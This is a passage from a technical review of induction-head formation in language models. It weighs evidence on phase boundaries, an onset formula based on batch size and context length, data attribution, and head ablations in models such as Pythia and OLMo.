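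Agreement between models depends strongly on what counts as learning a task. When Liu and colleagues instead used the time at which a model reached half of its own best accuracy, the average correlation fell to 0.53, and for one pair it was only 0.09. They reasonably explained that a weak model whose accuracy peaks at 10% reaches half of that at 5%, long before it can do the task.

The fixed threshold also has a problem, because the team ranked all the tasks that a model never learned as tied for last. Two models that fail at the same tasks therefore get more similar rankings, so part of the 0.81 average reflects which tasks are hard rather than the order in which models learn them.

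They also found that tasks with similar internal representations improve along similar curves. For each combined task, they predicted the whole accuracy curve from the curves of other tasks, giving more weight to those with similar representations. The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. We would expect this result if groups of related skills develop together, as the broad-phase view requires.

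The order in which models reached the threshold on different tasks supports only part of the view. They reached it at many different times, which shows a sequence but not obviously a small number of stages. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) also gives only partial support. It reports a consistent order of phases in OLMo 2 models from 1 to 32 billion parameters, but only on a single task.

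### Where induction falls in each timeline

Another division of training comes from PolyPythias, a set of extra Pythia training runs with different random seeds. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) summarises its two main phases: models acquire basic language abilities between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, and make most of their gains on standard tests between 10,000 and 100,000 steps. At 2.1 million tokens per step, the first phase runs from about 2 to 21 billion tokens and the second from about 21 to 210 billion.

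In the table, the position of induction is an estimate from the timings in other studies, because none of these studies followed induction heads.

| Study | Division of training | Likely position of induction |
|---|---|---|
| Michaelov and colleagues, all models | Word frequency, longer sequences, levelling off | After the frequency peak |
| Li and colleagues, OLMo 2 7B | Collapse to perhaps 8 billion tokens, expansion, contraction | During the collapse |
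| Bayazit and colleagues, Pythia 1B | Rapid learning of grammar from 0.13 to 4 billion tokens, then refinement | During the rapid learning |
| *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, GPT-2 | Start-up to 0.1 billion tokens, rapid learning to 10 billion, plateau | During the rapid learning |
| PolyPythias | Basic language from 2 to 21 billion tokens, most test gains from 21 to 210 billion | Near the start of the basic-language phase |
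| Liu and colleagues, ten models | Tasks learned one after another | Before the first useful checkpoint |

Induction comes early in all of these timelines, but they don't share a phase boundary near it. The phases seem to depend on what the researchers chose to measure. Pythia 1B, for example, had finished most of its rapid improvement on verb forms by 4 billion tokens, when the phase of basic language learning in the PolyPythias timeline had barely begun. Some of the disagreement must also come from differences in the models and their training.

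### Is a peak a boundary?

A peak in a smooth curve can look like the end of one stage and the start of another even when nothing special happens there. Suppose a model's log-probabilities are a mixture of word frequency, *u*, and five-word statistics, *f*:

$$m = (1-w)\,u + w f$$

If *u* and *f* have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, and two-word statistics are the average of the two, then the model's correlation with two-word statistics rises from 0.87 to 1 and falls back to 0.87 as *w* goes from 0 to 1 at a constant rate. The correlation peaks at *w* = 0.5, even though the model changes in the same way throughout. The successive peaks that Michaelov and colleagues found could arise like this.

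The rise and fall of the frequency weight is better evidence of a stage, because models first move towards a table of word frequencies and then away from it. The collapse and expansion that Li and colleagues found is also a reversal. But a reversal can be gradual, and Michaelov and colleagues used Pythia checkpoints whose step numbers mostly doubled from one to the next, so they could not have timed a sharp turn more precisely than to within a factor of two.

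A logarithmic time axis adds to the impression of distinct stages. The two PolyPythias phases have the same width on it, although the later one lasts ten times as long.

Defenders of the view can reply that the phases recur too regularly to be mere labels. Michaelov and colleagues had ten training runs for each of the five smallest Pythia sizes, and the curves for different seeds almost coincided. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that changing the order of the training data did not create new phases. However, its analysis fitted a single set of five training states to all the orderings together, so some of the agreement was built into the method.

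When models differ in more than their seed, the order of the phases is more consistent than their timing. Larger Pythia models generally entered the *n*-gram phases earlier than smaller ones, but the smaller of the two GPT-2 sizes that Michaelov and colleagues tested entered them earlier than the larger. Models that read half a million tokens per step also tended to enter the phases in fewer steps than Pythia, which read 2 million per step, so the phases don't begin after a fixed amount of text.

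The regularity of the phases shows that they are not accidents of one run, but it does not show that they have boundaries. Similarly, no stage of a child's growth ends at one metre, even though nearly every child reaches that height before one and a half metres, and at a fairly predictable age.

To find a boundary between phases, researchers would need evenly spaced checkpoints from a single run and several unrelated measures. The model's predictions, internal vectors and features should all change faster near the boundary than before or after it. If each measure changed fastest at a different time, "phase" would be a convenient name for part of a continuous process.

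A circuit can form quickly within a broad, gradual phase of a model's development. Xu's readings suggest that Pythia 1B gained a strong induction head between about 1 and 2 billion tokens, during the longer period in which it learned to match verbs to their subjects.

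## Whether the change is really sudden in large models

Xu's two measurements of Pythia 1B on either side of the change are about a billion tokens apart. That interval is a third of one percent of the model's training, but it is as much text as the model had been trained on by the first measurement. Whether the change counts as sudden depends on whether we compare the interval with all of training or only with the training before it.

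The special-case view and the hidden-changes view both require induction heads to form quickly in large models. The broad-phase view is consistent with a quick change but doesn't require one. It would gain support if the apparent jump came from the training settings, or from how researchers measure and plot it.

### Which settings move the change

Aoyama and colleagues trained small models on a billion tokens of English web text, varying the batch size (the number of sequences the model reads per step) from 4 to 512 and the context length from 4 to 2,048 tokens. They fitted three connected straight lines to each model's prefix-matching curve, one each for the flat start, the climb and the plateau, and took the onset to be the bend where the climb begins.

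They called a change in the onset "shifting" and a change in the steepness of the climb "slanting".

| Change in training | Onset, counted in steps | Climb |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batch | Earlier | No clear effect |
| Longer context | Earlier | Steeper |
| More passages with repeated pairs | No clear effect | Steeper |

To isolate the effect of repetition, they fixed the batch size and context length and varied the share of natural passages that contained a repeated pair of tokens. When only 30% did, no induction heads formed. We can be less sure than the table suggests that repetition has no effect on when the heads form. The rank correlation between repetition and onset was −0.64, which is fairly large, but they tested too few settings to distinguish it from chance.

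The same two-layer architecture can therefore produce a steep or a gentle climb, depending on the text and the context length. Large models normally train on contexts of more than a thousand tokens, and almost all of these contexts contain repeated pairs, so we expect their climbs to be near the steep end.

### A formula for the onset

From these experiments came a formula that Aoyama and colleagues presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. It gives the number of tokens *N* that a model has read at the onset:

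$$N = T \times B^{0.63} \times C^{0.38}, \qquad T = e^{13.26} \approx 570{,}000$$

Here *B* is the batch size in sequences and *C* is the context length in tokens. Dividing *N* by *B* × *C* gives the number of steps. Doubling the batch size cuts the steps needed by 23%, but each step uses twice as much text, so the onset comes after 55% more tokens. Doubling the context length cuts the steps needed by 35% and increases the tokens needed by 30%.

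This helps explain why earlier studies reported such different timings. Aoyama and Wilcox had found onsets from 64 million to 2 billion tokens, depending partly on batch size.

The team fitted the formula to 35 models. They had trained 29 of these themselves, with 50 to 350 million parameters, and the other six were Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion. The predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, but this is somewhat inflated because both counts include the factor *B* × *C*, which varied by a factor of thousands. In a harder test, predicting the number of steps for models left out of the fit, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation. That is still very good for a formula based on two settings known before training starts. The onset was also stable across random seeds, with a standard deviation of at most about 16% in the six configurations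 the team repeated.

Model size did not help to predict the onset. The best estimate of its effect was almost exactly zero, but the 95% confidence interval for a tenfold increase in size runs from 26% fewer steps before onset to 33% more. Extrapolated from 50 million parameters to 32 billion, the uncertainty is roughly a factor of two in either direction. Aoyama and colleagues described the range of sizes as more than three orders of magnitude, but 50 million to 7 billion is only about two. All six Pythia models used the same batch size and context length, so above 350 million parameters the formula has been fitted at only one combination of the two.

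The fit does extend the direct evidence on large models in one respect, by including a prefix-matching curve for Pythia 6.9B. Tigges and colleagues had measured only task performance for that model.

### Three worked predictions

The predictions below are calculated from the formula, not measured. Olsson and colleagues trained the 2022 models on 2.15 billion tokens in 2,048 steps with a context of 8,192 tokens, which gives a batch size of 128 sequences per step.

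| Model | Batch size | Context length | Predicted onset, in steps | Predicted onset, in billions of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1,024 | 2,048 | 390 | 0.8 |
| Models of 2022 | 128 | 8,192 | 360 | 0.4 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 2,048 | 4,096 | 200 | 1.7 |

The prediction for Pythia agrees well with the readings for Pythia 1B. Xu found that the selectivity of the model's strongest induction head was 0.2 at 0.54 billion tokens and 3.9 at 1.07 billion. The second value is low, but chance alone rarely produced more than about 1.5 at the next checkpoint, so the head seems to have started forming between the two readings. This agreement is only a consistency check, because Pythia 1B was one of the models used to fit the formula.

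For OLMo 2 32B, the predicted onset comes long before step 1,000, the earliest public checkpoint mentioned above, when the model had trained on 8.4 billion tokens. But OLMo 2 32B is well outside the range in which anyone has tested the formula. It has almost five times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit and trains on four times as many tokens per step.

The formula appears to become less accurate at large batch sizes. With a context of 1,024, increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 moved the onset from about step 970 to step 810, a reduction of 16% rather than the 40% the formula predicts. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that beyond some batch size, the extra text no longer improves each update, so the number of steps stops falling. If that had already happened at Pythia's batch size, OLMo 2 32B would also need about 390 steps, or 3.3 billion tokens.

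Long contexts could also cause a delay. They provide more repetition to learn from, but the model has to find a token's earlier occurrence among more tokens. Aoyama and colleagues saw hints of later onsets at their longest contexts, though they could not tell whether this was the reason.

### Why the 2022 window comes so much later

The formula's prediction differs most from the original study's result. It predicts an onset at about 0.4 billion tokens, but Olsson and colleagues reported a window of 1 to 3 billion for the small models and 2.5 to 5 billion for models of all sizes.

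Part of the gap arises because the formula dates the start of the change, at the first bend in the prefix-matching curve, whereas the 2022 window covers the period in which the gain from context grows. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) retrained Pythia 14M with frequent checkpoints and found that its induction score rose mainly between steps 1,200 and 2,000. If other models take similarly long, the rise ends at less than twice the step at which it starts, which is too small a difference to explain the whole gap.

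The formula also got the onset wrong in that experiment. It predicts step 390 for every Pythia model, but the change in Pythia 14M began about three times as late. Pythia 14M is smaller than any model used in the fit, and perhaps size does affect the onset in very small models.

The learning rate is another likely reason. In the runs of Aoyama and colleagues, it peaked after 1% of training, or 10 million tokens, and the onset came later than that in all six settings they repeated. The small models of 2022 warmed up over 1.5 billion tokens. If the increase was linear, their learning rate had reached only a quarter of its peak by the predicted onset.

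For a rough correction, suppose that a model's progress towards induction is proportional to its learning rate. If the warm-up lasts *w* billion tokens and the formula predicts an onset at *N* billion, the corrected onset is

$$n = \sqrt{2wN}$$

as long as this is less than *w*. With *w* = 1.5 and *N* = 0.37, the onset moves to about 1.1 billion tokens, near the start of the small models' window. It still doesn't reach the 2.5 billion reported for the full-scale models. The long context may account for some of the remainder, and so may the wide spacing of the checkpoints.

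The same correction moves the predicted onset for OLMo 2 32B, whose warm-up lasted 16.8 billion tokens, from 1.7 billion tokens to about 7.4 billion, or step 890. In that case, the public checkpoint from step 1,000 would show the heads just beginning to form, and later checkpoints could capture the rest of the change.

Progress is unlikely to be exactly proportional to the learning rate, so this estimate could be far off. It can be checked on OLMo 2 7B, which has the same context length but half as many tokens per step. The uncorrected formula puts that model's onset at about step 250. If the model also warmed up over 2,000 steps, the corrected onset is at about step 1,000. The early public checkpoints that Neelectric listed span both steps. Finding strong induction heads at step 600 would count against the correction, and not finding them at step 900 would count against the uncorrected formula.

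### How the axis changes the picture

On a linear axis, any early change will look sudden if the training run is long enough. A change between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens takes up 0.8% of the width of a plot that covers 300 billion tokens. On a plot that covers 4 trillion tokens, the same change takes up 0.06% of the width and looks like a vertical line.

A logarithmic axis avoids this problem by giving every doubling of the text the same width, but it can make steady growth look sudden late in training. A score that rises at a constant rate from the first token to the last appears flat across most of the axis and then shoots up, with half of the rise in the final doubling.

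Comparing the length of the climb with the wait before it is more informative, because this ratio doesn't depend on how long training continues afterwards. In Pythia 14M, the climb took 800 steps (about 1.7 billion tokens) after a wait of 1,200, so it lasted two-thirds as long as the wait. In the toy problem of Singh and colleagues, in which training has to find three numbers that depend on each other, the drop in the loss lasted about a sixth as long as the plateau. By this measure, the change in Pythia 14M is fast but far from instantaneous.

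We can't calculate this ratio precisely for the larger models. The three-line fit doesn't solve the problem, because it produces a bend for any curve that rises and then levels off. For the six Pythia models, the public checkpoints nearest the predicted onset are at 0.54, 1.07 and 2.1 billion tokens, so even the position of the bend is uncertain by about a factor of two. Even if the formula correctly predicts when the climb starts in Pythia 6.9B, we still don't know how steep the climb is.

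### How the threshold changes the date

Tigges and colleagues saw induction heads appear soon after 2 billion tokens in Pythia, while Xu gave 20 billion for OLMoE, simply the date of its first public checkpoint, and 23 billion for OLMo 1B. The date for OLMo 1B depends on what Xu required:

| Requirement for OLMo 1B | First checkpoint that meets it, in billions of tokens |
|---|---|
| One of the three final induction heads passes the test | 2 |
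| Two of the three pass | 10 |
| Any three heads pass | 23 |
| All three final heads pass | 3,048 |

The last date comes from a single head whose selectivity rose from about 1 to 56 during training. The threshold was 50, so a slightly stricter one would have excluded this head from the final circuit. The table is consistent with an early onset. OLMo 1B was trained on about 2 million tokens per step, so the formula predicts an onset before its first public checkpoint, whether the context length is 2,048 or 4,096.

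Dating the change by when the *final* heads have formed is especially misleading, because models replace some of their induction heads. The two strongest heads in OLMoE at 20 billion tokens had selectivities above 150, but these had fallen to 3 or less by the end of training. A researcher who followed only the final heads would miss both and date the change too late.

A threshold can also hide a sudden change completely. Aoyama and colleagues scored their models on repeated random sequences by how often the correct token ranked first. By that measure, the model trained with a batch size of 512 seemed to have failed to learn the task, but the correct token's average rank had improved abruptly, though not to first place.

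### Whether particular passages set it off

An oddity in the text that the 2022 models shared might have triggered the change in all of them. Chen and colleagues tested this kind of explanation by tracing an induction head back to the training passages that strengthened it. They estimated the influence of each passage *z* as

$$I(z) = -\nabla L(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla f$$

where *L*(*z*) is the loss on the passage and *f* is how strongly the head promotes the correct token on repeated random sequences. The gradients ∇ include only the head's own parameters, and *H* describes how the loss curves as those parameters change. A positive result means that training on the passage should improve the head.

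The most influential passages were full of repetition, and included XML files, computer code, mathematical markup and junk such as "AczgAczgAczg". To check that these passages mattered, Chen and colleagues retrained four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Removing about a tenth of the passages, starting with the most influential, delayed the induction heads, and adding copies of influential passages made them form sooner. Doing the same with random passages had little effect. The heads eventually reached similar scores whether the team had removed passages or added them.

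Chen and colleagues divided the critical period of Pythia 14M, from step 1,000 to step 2,000, into 100-step intervals. The influential passages were spread evenly across these intervals, even though the induction score rose sharply partway through. When the team replaced the influential passages from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with ones from earlier or later intervals, the replacements also worked better than random passages. The score still rose when the team randomly masked 95% of the passages to keep them from affecting the parameters.

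The change therefore doesn't require a burst of special text. Chen and colleagues concluded that ordinary training pushes the model steadily towards induction, and that the heads form quickly once enough of this push has accumulated. In the toy problem of Singh and colleagues, a constant training signal likewise produces a long plateau and then a fast drop. The masking result also roughly fits the onset formula. Keeping one passage in twenty is like using a batch of about 50 sequences, which should make the change take about three times as many steps but not prevent it.

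The influential passages were also spread evenly in the three larger Pythia models, but the team ran the replacement and masking tests only on the smallest. For OLMo 2 1B and 7B, the team traced the influential passages without retraining the models and found looser kinds of repetition, such as tables and lists built from a template. These results identify what helps induction heads in larger models, but don't measure how suddenly the heads form.

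Two results suggest that the process doesn't change much with size, at least up to 160 million parameters. Chen and colleagues generated artificial text from patterns that had influenced the 14-million-parameter model, and this text raised the induction score by 10% to 16% in all four models. The critical period also ended sooner in the larger models, at step 800 in the largest and step 2,000 in the smallest, although all four had the same batch size and context length. If the climb became more gradual as models grew, we would expect it to end later in the larger ones.

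### Whether a scheduled change sets it off

Olsson and colleagues reported that the window did not line up with any scheduled change in the learning rate or in weight decay, which keeps parameters small. The small models' warm-up did overlap with the start of their window. But under the same schedule, the gain from context came earlier in the architecture that made matching easier, so the timing also depends on what the model has to learn.

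The runs of Aoyama and colleagues provide cleaner evidence. With a batch size of 512 and a context of 1,024, for example, the warm-up ended at 10 million tokens and the onset came at about 430 million. The prefix-matching score rose abruptly at the onset, although the batch size was constant throughout and the learning rate was declining smoothly. This makes it hard to attribute the jump to the training settings in models of up to 350 million parameters. The Pythia models also kept one batch size throughout, which extends part of this argument to 6.9 billion parameters.

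The evidence for a sudden change is weakest for the two largest models in the 2022 study, which have 2.7 and 13 billion parameters. Their training switched to more tokens per step at some point after 2.15 billion tokens, and the reported window for the phase change starts at 2.5 billion. Using more tokens per step makes each update less noisy, which can lower the loss without any new circuit, so the switch could have caused some of the bump.

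The increase can't have caused the whole change, because the four smaller full-scale models went through the same change without it. The increase could still have altered the timing or steepness of the change in the two largest models. With at most one checkpoint inside the window, we can't separate the schedule's effect from the heads' effect.

The evidence that induction heads form early in the 13-billion-parameter model is good, but the evidence that they form abruptly is much weaker. Researchers could settle the question by training such a model on only the first 5 billion tokens, less than 2% of a 300-billion-token run. Keeping the batch size constant and saving a checkpoint every 50 steps would show how long the heads take to form.

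## Whether induction heads account for the jump in in-context learning in large models

Even if induction heads form early in a 13-billion-parameter model, something else could cause the jump in its in-context learning score. What looks like a single phase change might be several circuits forming during the same few billion tokens, with induction heads simply the easiest to detect.

The claim that induction heads account for the jump can mean that they form when the jump happens, that the jump would not happen without them, or that the finished model still needs them to benefit from context. One of these can be true while another is false. For example, the heads could form during the jump without causing it, or they could cause it but no longer be needed in the finished model.

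### How Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence

Olsson and colleagues separated a modest claim, that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning, from a bold one, that they contribute most of it. They graded their evidence for each:

| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
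| Induction heads contribute most | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

For large models, the claim that induction heads account for the jump in in-context learning rests mainly on timing. Over 75% of the final gain from context appears during the phase-change window, and Olsson and colleagues noted that one might naively credit induction heads with that share. But timing alone doesn't establish what produces the gain. Causal evidence comes from changing a model and observing the effect.

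They suggested a specific way the inference could fail. The window may be when a model first learns to pass information from one layer to the next. That would make induction heads possible, along with many other circuits that need two layers, and all of them could contribute to the jump.

### Making induction heads easier to form

If induction heads cause the jump, making them easier to form should bring it forward. Olsson and colleagues did this with the altered architecture described earlier, which they called a "smeared key". For head *h* at position *j*, they replaced the usual key with

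$$k_j^h \;\leftarrow\; \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\,k_{j-1}^h$$

Each head learns a single number α, which σ maps to the range from 0 to 1. When σ(α) is 1, the head works as usual. At lower values, the key at "leys" also contains the key of the "urs" before it, so a query from a later "urs" can match the key at "leys" without a previous-token head.

The change made the gain from context come earlier in two-layer models, which is more informative than the gain's appearance in one-layer models. If induction were only one of several major causes, part of the gain should have come early and the rest at the usual time. Olsson and colleagues judged that the results matched the simpler prediction, that the whole gain would come early.

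"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates its smeared-key evidence as weak for large models. The models it presents for this experiment have only one or two layers, so a circuit that needs many heads or many layers could not have appeared in them. The smeared key also helps any head that uses the identity of the previous token, so the experiment doesn't perfectly isolate induction.

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tried a similar change at a much larger scale in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*. They let each head mix in the previous token's value as well as its key, and proved that one such layer can perform induction. In a toy task, it learned to do so much faster than an ordinary two-layer model. They also trained models with 2.9 and 19 billion parameters and reported better performance or faster convergence. The 19-billion-parameter model is larger than any in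 the 2022 study, but scores on standard benchmarks don't show whether the jump came earlier. Repeating the comparison using the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens would extend the smeared-key test to large models.

### Removing heads from small models

The ablations are the strongest evidence in the 2022 paper. Olsson and colleagues switched off one head at a time and measured the loss on 10,000 examples. They repeated this across checkpoints, running more than 50,000 ablations in total. In small models without MLPs, induction heads accounted for almost all the gain from context between the start of the phase change and the end of training.

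Removing most of the other heads increased the score. Olsson and colleagues explained that some tokens can be predicted either from general knowledge or by copying, so copying helps more when a model's general knowledge is damaged. Suppose the damage raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.2 nats at the 50th token and from 2.6 to 2.7 at the 500th. The model is worse at both positions, but its score has increased from 0.4 to 0.5.

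The results are harder to interpret in models with MLPs, where the gain in in-context learning can also come from MLPs processing what the heads retrieve. Removing heads one at a time can also understate their importance, because another head may be doing the same job. The 2022 paper includes no ablations of the full-scale models, so it does not directly test whether their gain depends on induction heads.

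### A score that does not grow with size

After the phase change, the gain from context is about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model, which Olsson and colleagues called one of their stranger observations. To check whether this depended on the choice of positions, they compared the final token of the 8,192-token context with various earlier ones and found only slight differences between models. Around the 100th token, small models gained slightly more than large ones, perhaps because they were picking up easy information that the large models had already used.

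Large models already have most of their advantage by the tenth token, so that part cancels out of the score. An equal gain may also be harder to achieve from a lower starting loss. If a small model's loss falls from 4.0 to 3.6 nats and a large model's falls from 2.5 to 2.1, both improve by 0.4 nats, but the small model has removed 10% of its loss and the large one 16%.

The score stays constant at 0.4 nats across a thousandfold increase in model size, which fits the idea that induction serves the same function at every size. But large models are much better at learning tasks from examples in a prompt, so the score must not be measuring whatever produces that improvement.

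A model can have a higher in-context learning score and still predict worse. Kapl and colleagues compared three types of 3-billion-parameter model trained on the same text. The looped model's loss fell more than the ordinary model's between the 50th token and later ones, but only because it started from worse predictions. Its loss was still higher at the end of the context.

### Other circuits in the same window

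Olsson and colleagues thought the most compelling alternative to their account was that other "composition heads" form during the phase change. Like induction heads, these use the outputs of heads in earlier layers. A large model has many more heads than a small one, so it has room for circuits that don't fit in a small model. Above some size, these circuits might together account for more of the jump than induction heads do.

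They replied that nothing in their measurements looked different in large models, and that they would expect some visible sign if another mechanism took over at some size. This is a reasonable argument against a large change in how the in-context learning score behaves, but the score is too coarse to show which heads produce it.

Induction is also hard to separate from other mechanisms that might explain in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues found heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that passed their tests for induction on random tokens but also did more abstract work. Given the same sentence in English, French and German, one head attended to the word whose translation should come next. Another handled lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put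 about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same combination of categories, compared with roughly 25% if it had treated the four combinations alike.

Removing a head like this disables both its copying and its more abstract functions. An ablation can therefore make induction look essential to a task that depends on one of the head's other functions.

### Function vector heads

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with "function vector" heads, which carry a summary of the task that the examples in a prompt illustrate. They studied 12 fully trained models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including seven sizes of Pythia.

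To find these heads, researchers first spoil a prompt. In "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", for example, they shuffle the capitals among the countries so that the examples no longer show a clear task. They then replace one head's output with its average output ā on intact prompts for the same task and see how much more likely the correct answer *y* becomes:

$$\text{function vector score} = P(y \mid \text{spoiled prompt},\, a := \bar{a}) - P(y \mid \text{spoiled prompt})$$

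If inserting one head's usual output makes "Cairo" much more likely, that output must carry information about the task.

Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function vector score. The two groups did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. However, function vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90–95% of all heads, so removing the heads with the highest induction scores also removes some function vector heads.

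They removed between 1% and 20% of heads, replacing each one's output with its average, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. Removing induction heads hurt accuracy more than removing random heads. When they spared the top function vector heads, most of that effect disappeared, and in models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt accuracy about as much as removing random ones. Removing function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy severely, and the difference between the two kinds of removal grew with model size.

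This weakens the earlier evidence from OPT-66B, where induction heads overlapped with the heads that mattered for learning tasks from examples. That study did not control for function vectors, so the overlap may reflect heads that both perform induction and produce function vectors.

The in-context learning score gave the opposite result. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the score more than removing function vector heads, though the gap shrank in larger models. In the smallest models, removing either group had little more effect than removing random heads. That result is hard to reconcile with the 2022 ablations, although the strongest of those used models without MLPs, and Yin and Steinhardt did not remove heads that belonged to both groups.

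Kapl and colleagues found the same split in their 3-billion-parameter models, and their losses at each position help explain it. When they removed 9% of heads, the increase in loss from removing induction heads kept growing through the context, while the increase from removing function vector heads largely levelled off and so affected the score less. In the ordinary model, induction heads mattered more to the score, although function vector heads mattered more to the loss even late in the context.

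Function vector heads do not seem to be part of the phase change. In Pythia, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads appear at around step 1,000 (2 billion tokens) and function vector heads at around step 16,000 (34 billion tokens). Induction scores rose sharply, while function vector scores rose gradually until the end of training. Yin and Steinhardt used only eight checkpoints per model, so these timings are rough, but a sixteenfold difference is too large for checkpoint spacing to explain.

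Other kinds of head could still form during the phase change. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes "concept" induction heads, which copy whole words and their meanings instead of single tokens. When the team removed the ordinary induction heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly. Concept heads learn to attend to the ends of words over the course of training, which suggests that they form gradually, but the two kinds of head may begin forming together.

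### Training a model without the incentive to copy

Many function vector heads in Pythia started with high induction scores, which fell as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They conjectured that induction helps models learn the more complex function vector mechanism, and suggested testing this by removing induction heads during training.

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* reports something close to that test. It trained two one-billion-parameter models on 42 billion tokens, using Pythia's architecture and settings. One was trained normally. For the other, the loss left out every token that completed a pair already seen in the context, so copying that token did not lower the loss. This excluded 31.7% of tokens.

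By the end of training, the model with no incentive to copy was 66% less accurate than the ordinary model at completing repeated random sequences. Only one of its heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, and that head developed gradually over 1,800 steps. The smaller amount of training signal was not responsible for the difference. A third model, which ignored the same number of tokens chosen at random, completed 93.5% of the sequences at step 5,000, almost the same as the ordinary model's 93.7%, while the model with no incentive to copy completed 13.3%.

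The team saved a checkpoint of the ordinary model every 100 steps, or about 0.2 billion tokens, so a window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens would contain about 12 checkpoints. This is far better resolution than the full-scale models of 2022 provide, and the in-context learning score still rose suddenly. The result independently confirms the jump at one billion parameters.

The model with no incentive to copy showed no sudden rise, and its score got worse during training. The ordinary model also showed no sudden rise when the team scored it only on texts in which neither the 50th nor the 500th token could be predicted by copying a repeated pair. On those texts, the two models' scores were statistically indistinguishable. At this size, the jump therefore seems to consist almost entirely of learning to exploit repeated text.

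That counts against the idea that the jump combines many unrelated circuits. It doesn't show that standard induction heads account for the whole jump, because leaving repeated pairs out of the loss discourages every mechanism that predicts them.

The results were quite different for few-shot learning, the ability to learn a task from a handful of examples. The team tested 34 tasks that require more than copying, such as naming a country's capital or forming a plural. With five examples, the ordinary model averaged 20.6% and the model with no incentive to copy averaged 19.5%. When the right answer never appeared among the examples, the ordinary model averaged 15.1% and the other 22.1%. Both models began to improve at about the same time, and function vector heads still formed in the model with no incentive to copy. A comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

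The second pair of averages probably makes the model that was discouraged from copying look better than it is. That model seems to have learned to avoid repetition, which helps when the right answer is guaranteed not to be in the examples. Under this rule, its accuracy at judging whether a text is positive or negative rose from 17% to 37%, while the ordinary model's fell from 65% to 3%. The results on forming plurals and past tenses are easier to interpret, because excluding the answer made no difference there. The model discouraged from copying still did better, scoring 77% against 64% on plurals and 78% against 55% on past tenses.

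So a model can begin to learn tasks from examples without going through the phase change. This makes a strong version of the stepping-stone conjecture unlikely, but a weak version is still possible. The model kept some ability to copy, and training ended at step 19,900, soon after function vector heads appear in Pythia. A lack of induction heads might still have limited its in-context learning if training had continued.

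### Do finished models still need induction heads?

Induction heads account for the jump on tasks that resemble copying. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports tests on artificial token sequences that models had to learn to predict from the context. Removing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance, perhaps because it had another way to do the task or because the researchers missed some of the heads it used. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect on any of the models.

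The induction heads in a finished model are often not the ones that formed during the phase change. Xu compared the heads that passed the selectivity test when induction first appeared with those that passed at the end of training. Of the heads that passed at either point, 33% passed at both in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, and 29% did in OLMoE. In OLMo 1B, the overlap was low only because new heads started doing induction. In the other two models, strong early heads also stopped doing it.

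Xu removed these former induction heads to see whether they still mattered. In Pythia 1B, removing three of them when the circuit first formed lowered accuracy on a test of induction by 10.2 percentage points, but removing them at the end of training had no measurable effect. By then they had become attention sinks, heads that put most of their attention on the first token, whatever it is.

The former induction heads in OLMoE kept more of their importance. Removing them caused a drop of 10.3 points at the first public checkpoint and 4.0 at the end. By then, the selectivity of one of the two strongest early heads had collapsed, but removing that head alone still caused a drop of 3.1 points. It had switched to attending to the previous occurrence of the current token, which is useful for finding what came next. Another head had attended this way all along and never qualified as an induction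 head, yet removing it caused a drop of 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer.

The standard test for induction heads can therefore miss necessary parts of the circuit. The final effects look small partly because the models answered only 4–5% of these test questions correctly by then, so a 4-point loss is most of their accuracy. Because accuracy was so low, Xu had to compare each result with several random ablations. Each model also came from a single training run.

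If we remove the induction heads of a finished model and its score hardly changes, induction heads may still have caused the jump, because the heads that caused it may since have changed function or been replaced by other heads.

### What a head start in induction is worth

Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, tested the effect of induction heads by installing them before training. They first trained a 127-million-parameter model on one body of text, then reset everything tied to its vocabulary and trained it again on English. The first stage helped a great deal at first. After 10 million words of English, the best model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) was 45% lower than that of a model starting from random parameters, a difference of about 0.6 nats in loss.

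To find out what carried the benefit, they transplanted parts of a trained model into a random one and measured how much of the benefit remained after 30 million words:

| Transplanted into a random model | Share of the benefit |
|---|---|
| First layer only | 14% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% |
| First layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads | 79% |
| Induction circuit built by hand | 102% |

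Conversely, when Fittschen and colleagues replaced the circuit in the trained model with random parameters and kept everything else, only 6% of the benefit remained. The hand-built circuit is particularly convincing evidence because it contained no information about any language. They wrote its parameters using a few statistics measured in the trained model on random tokens.

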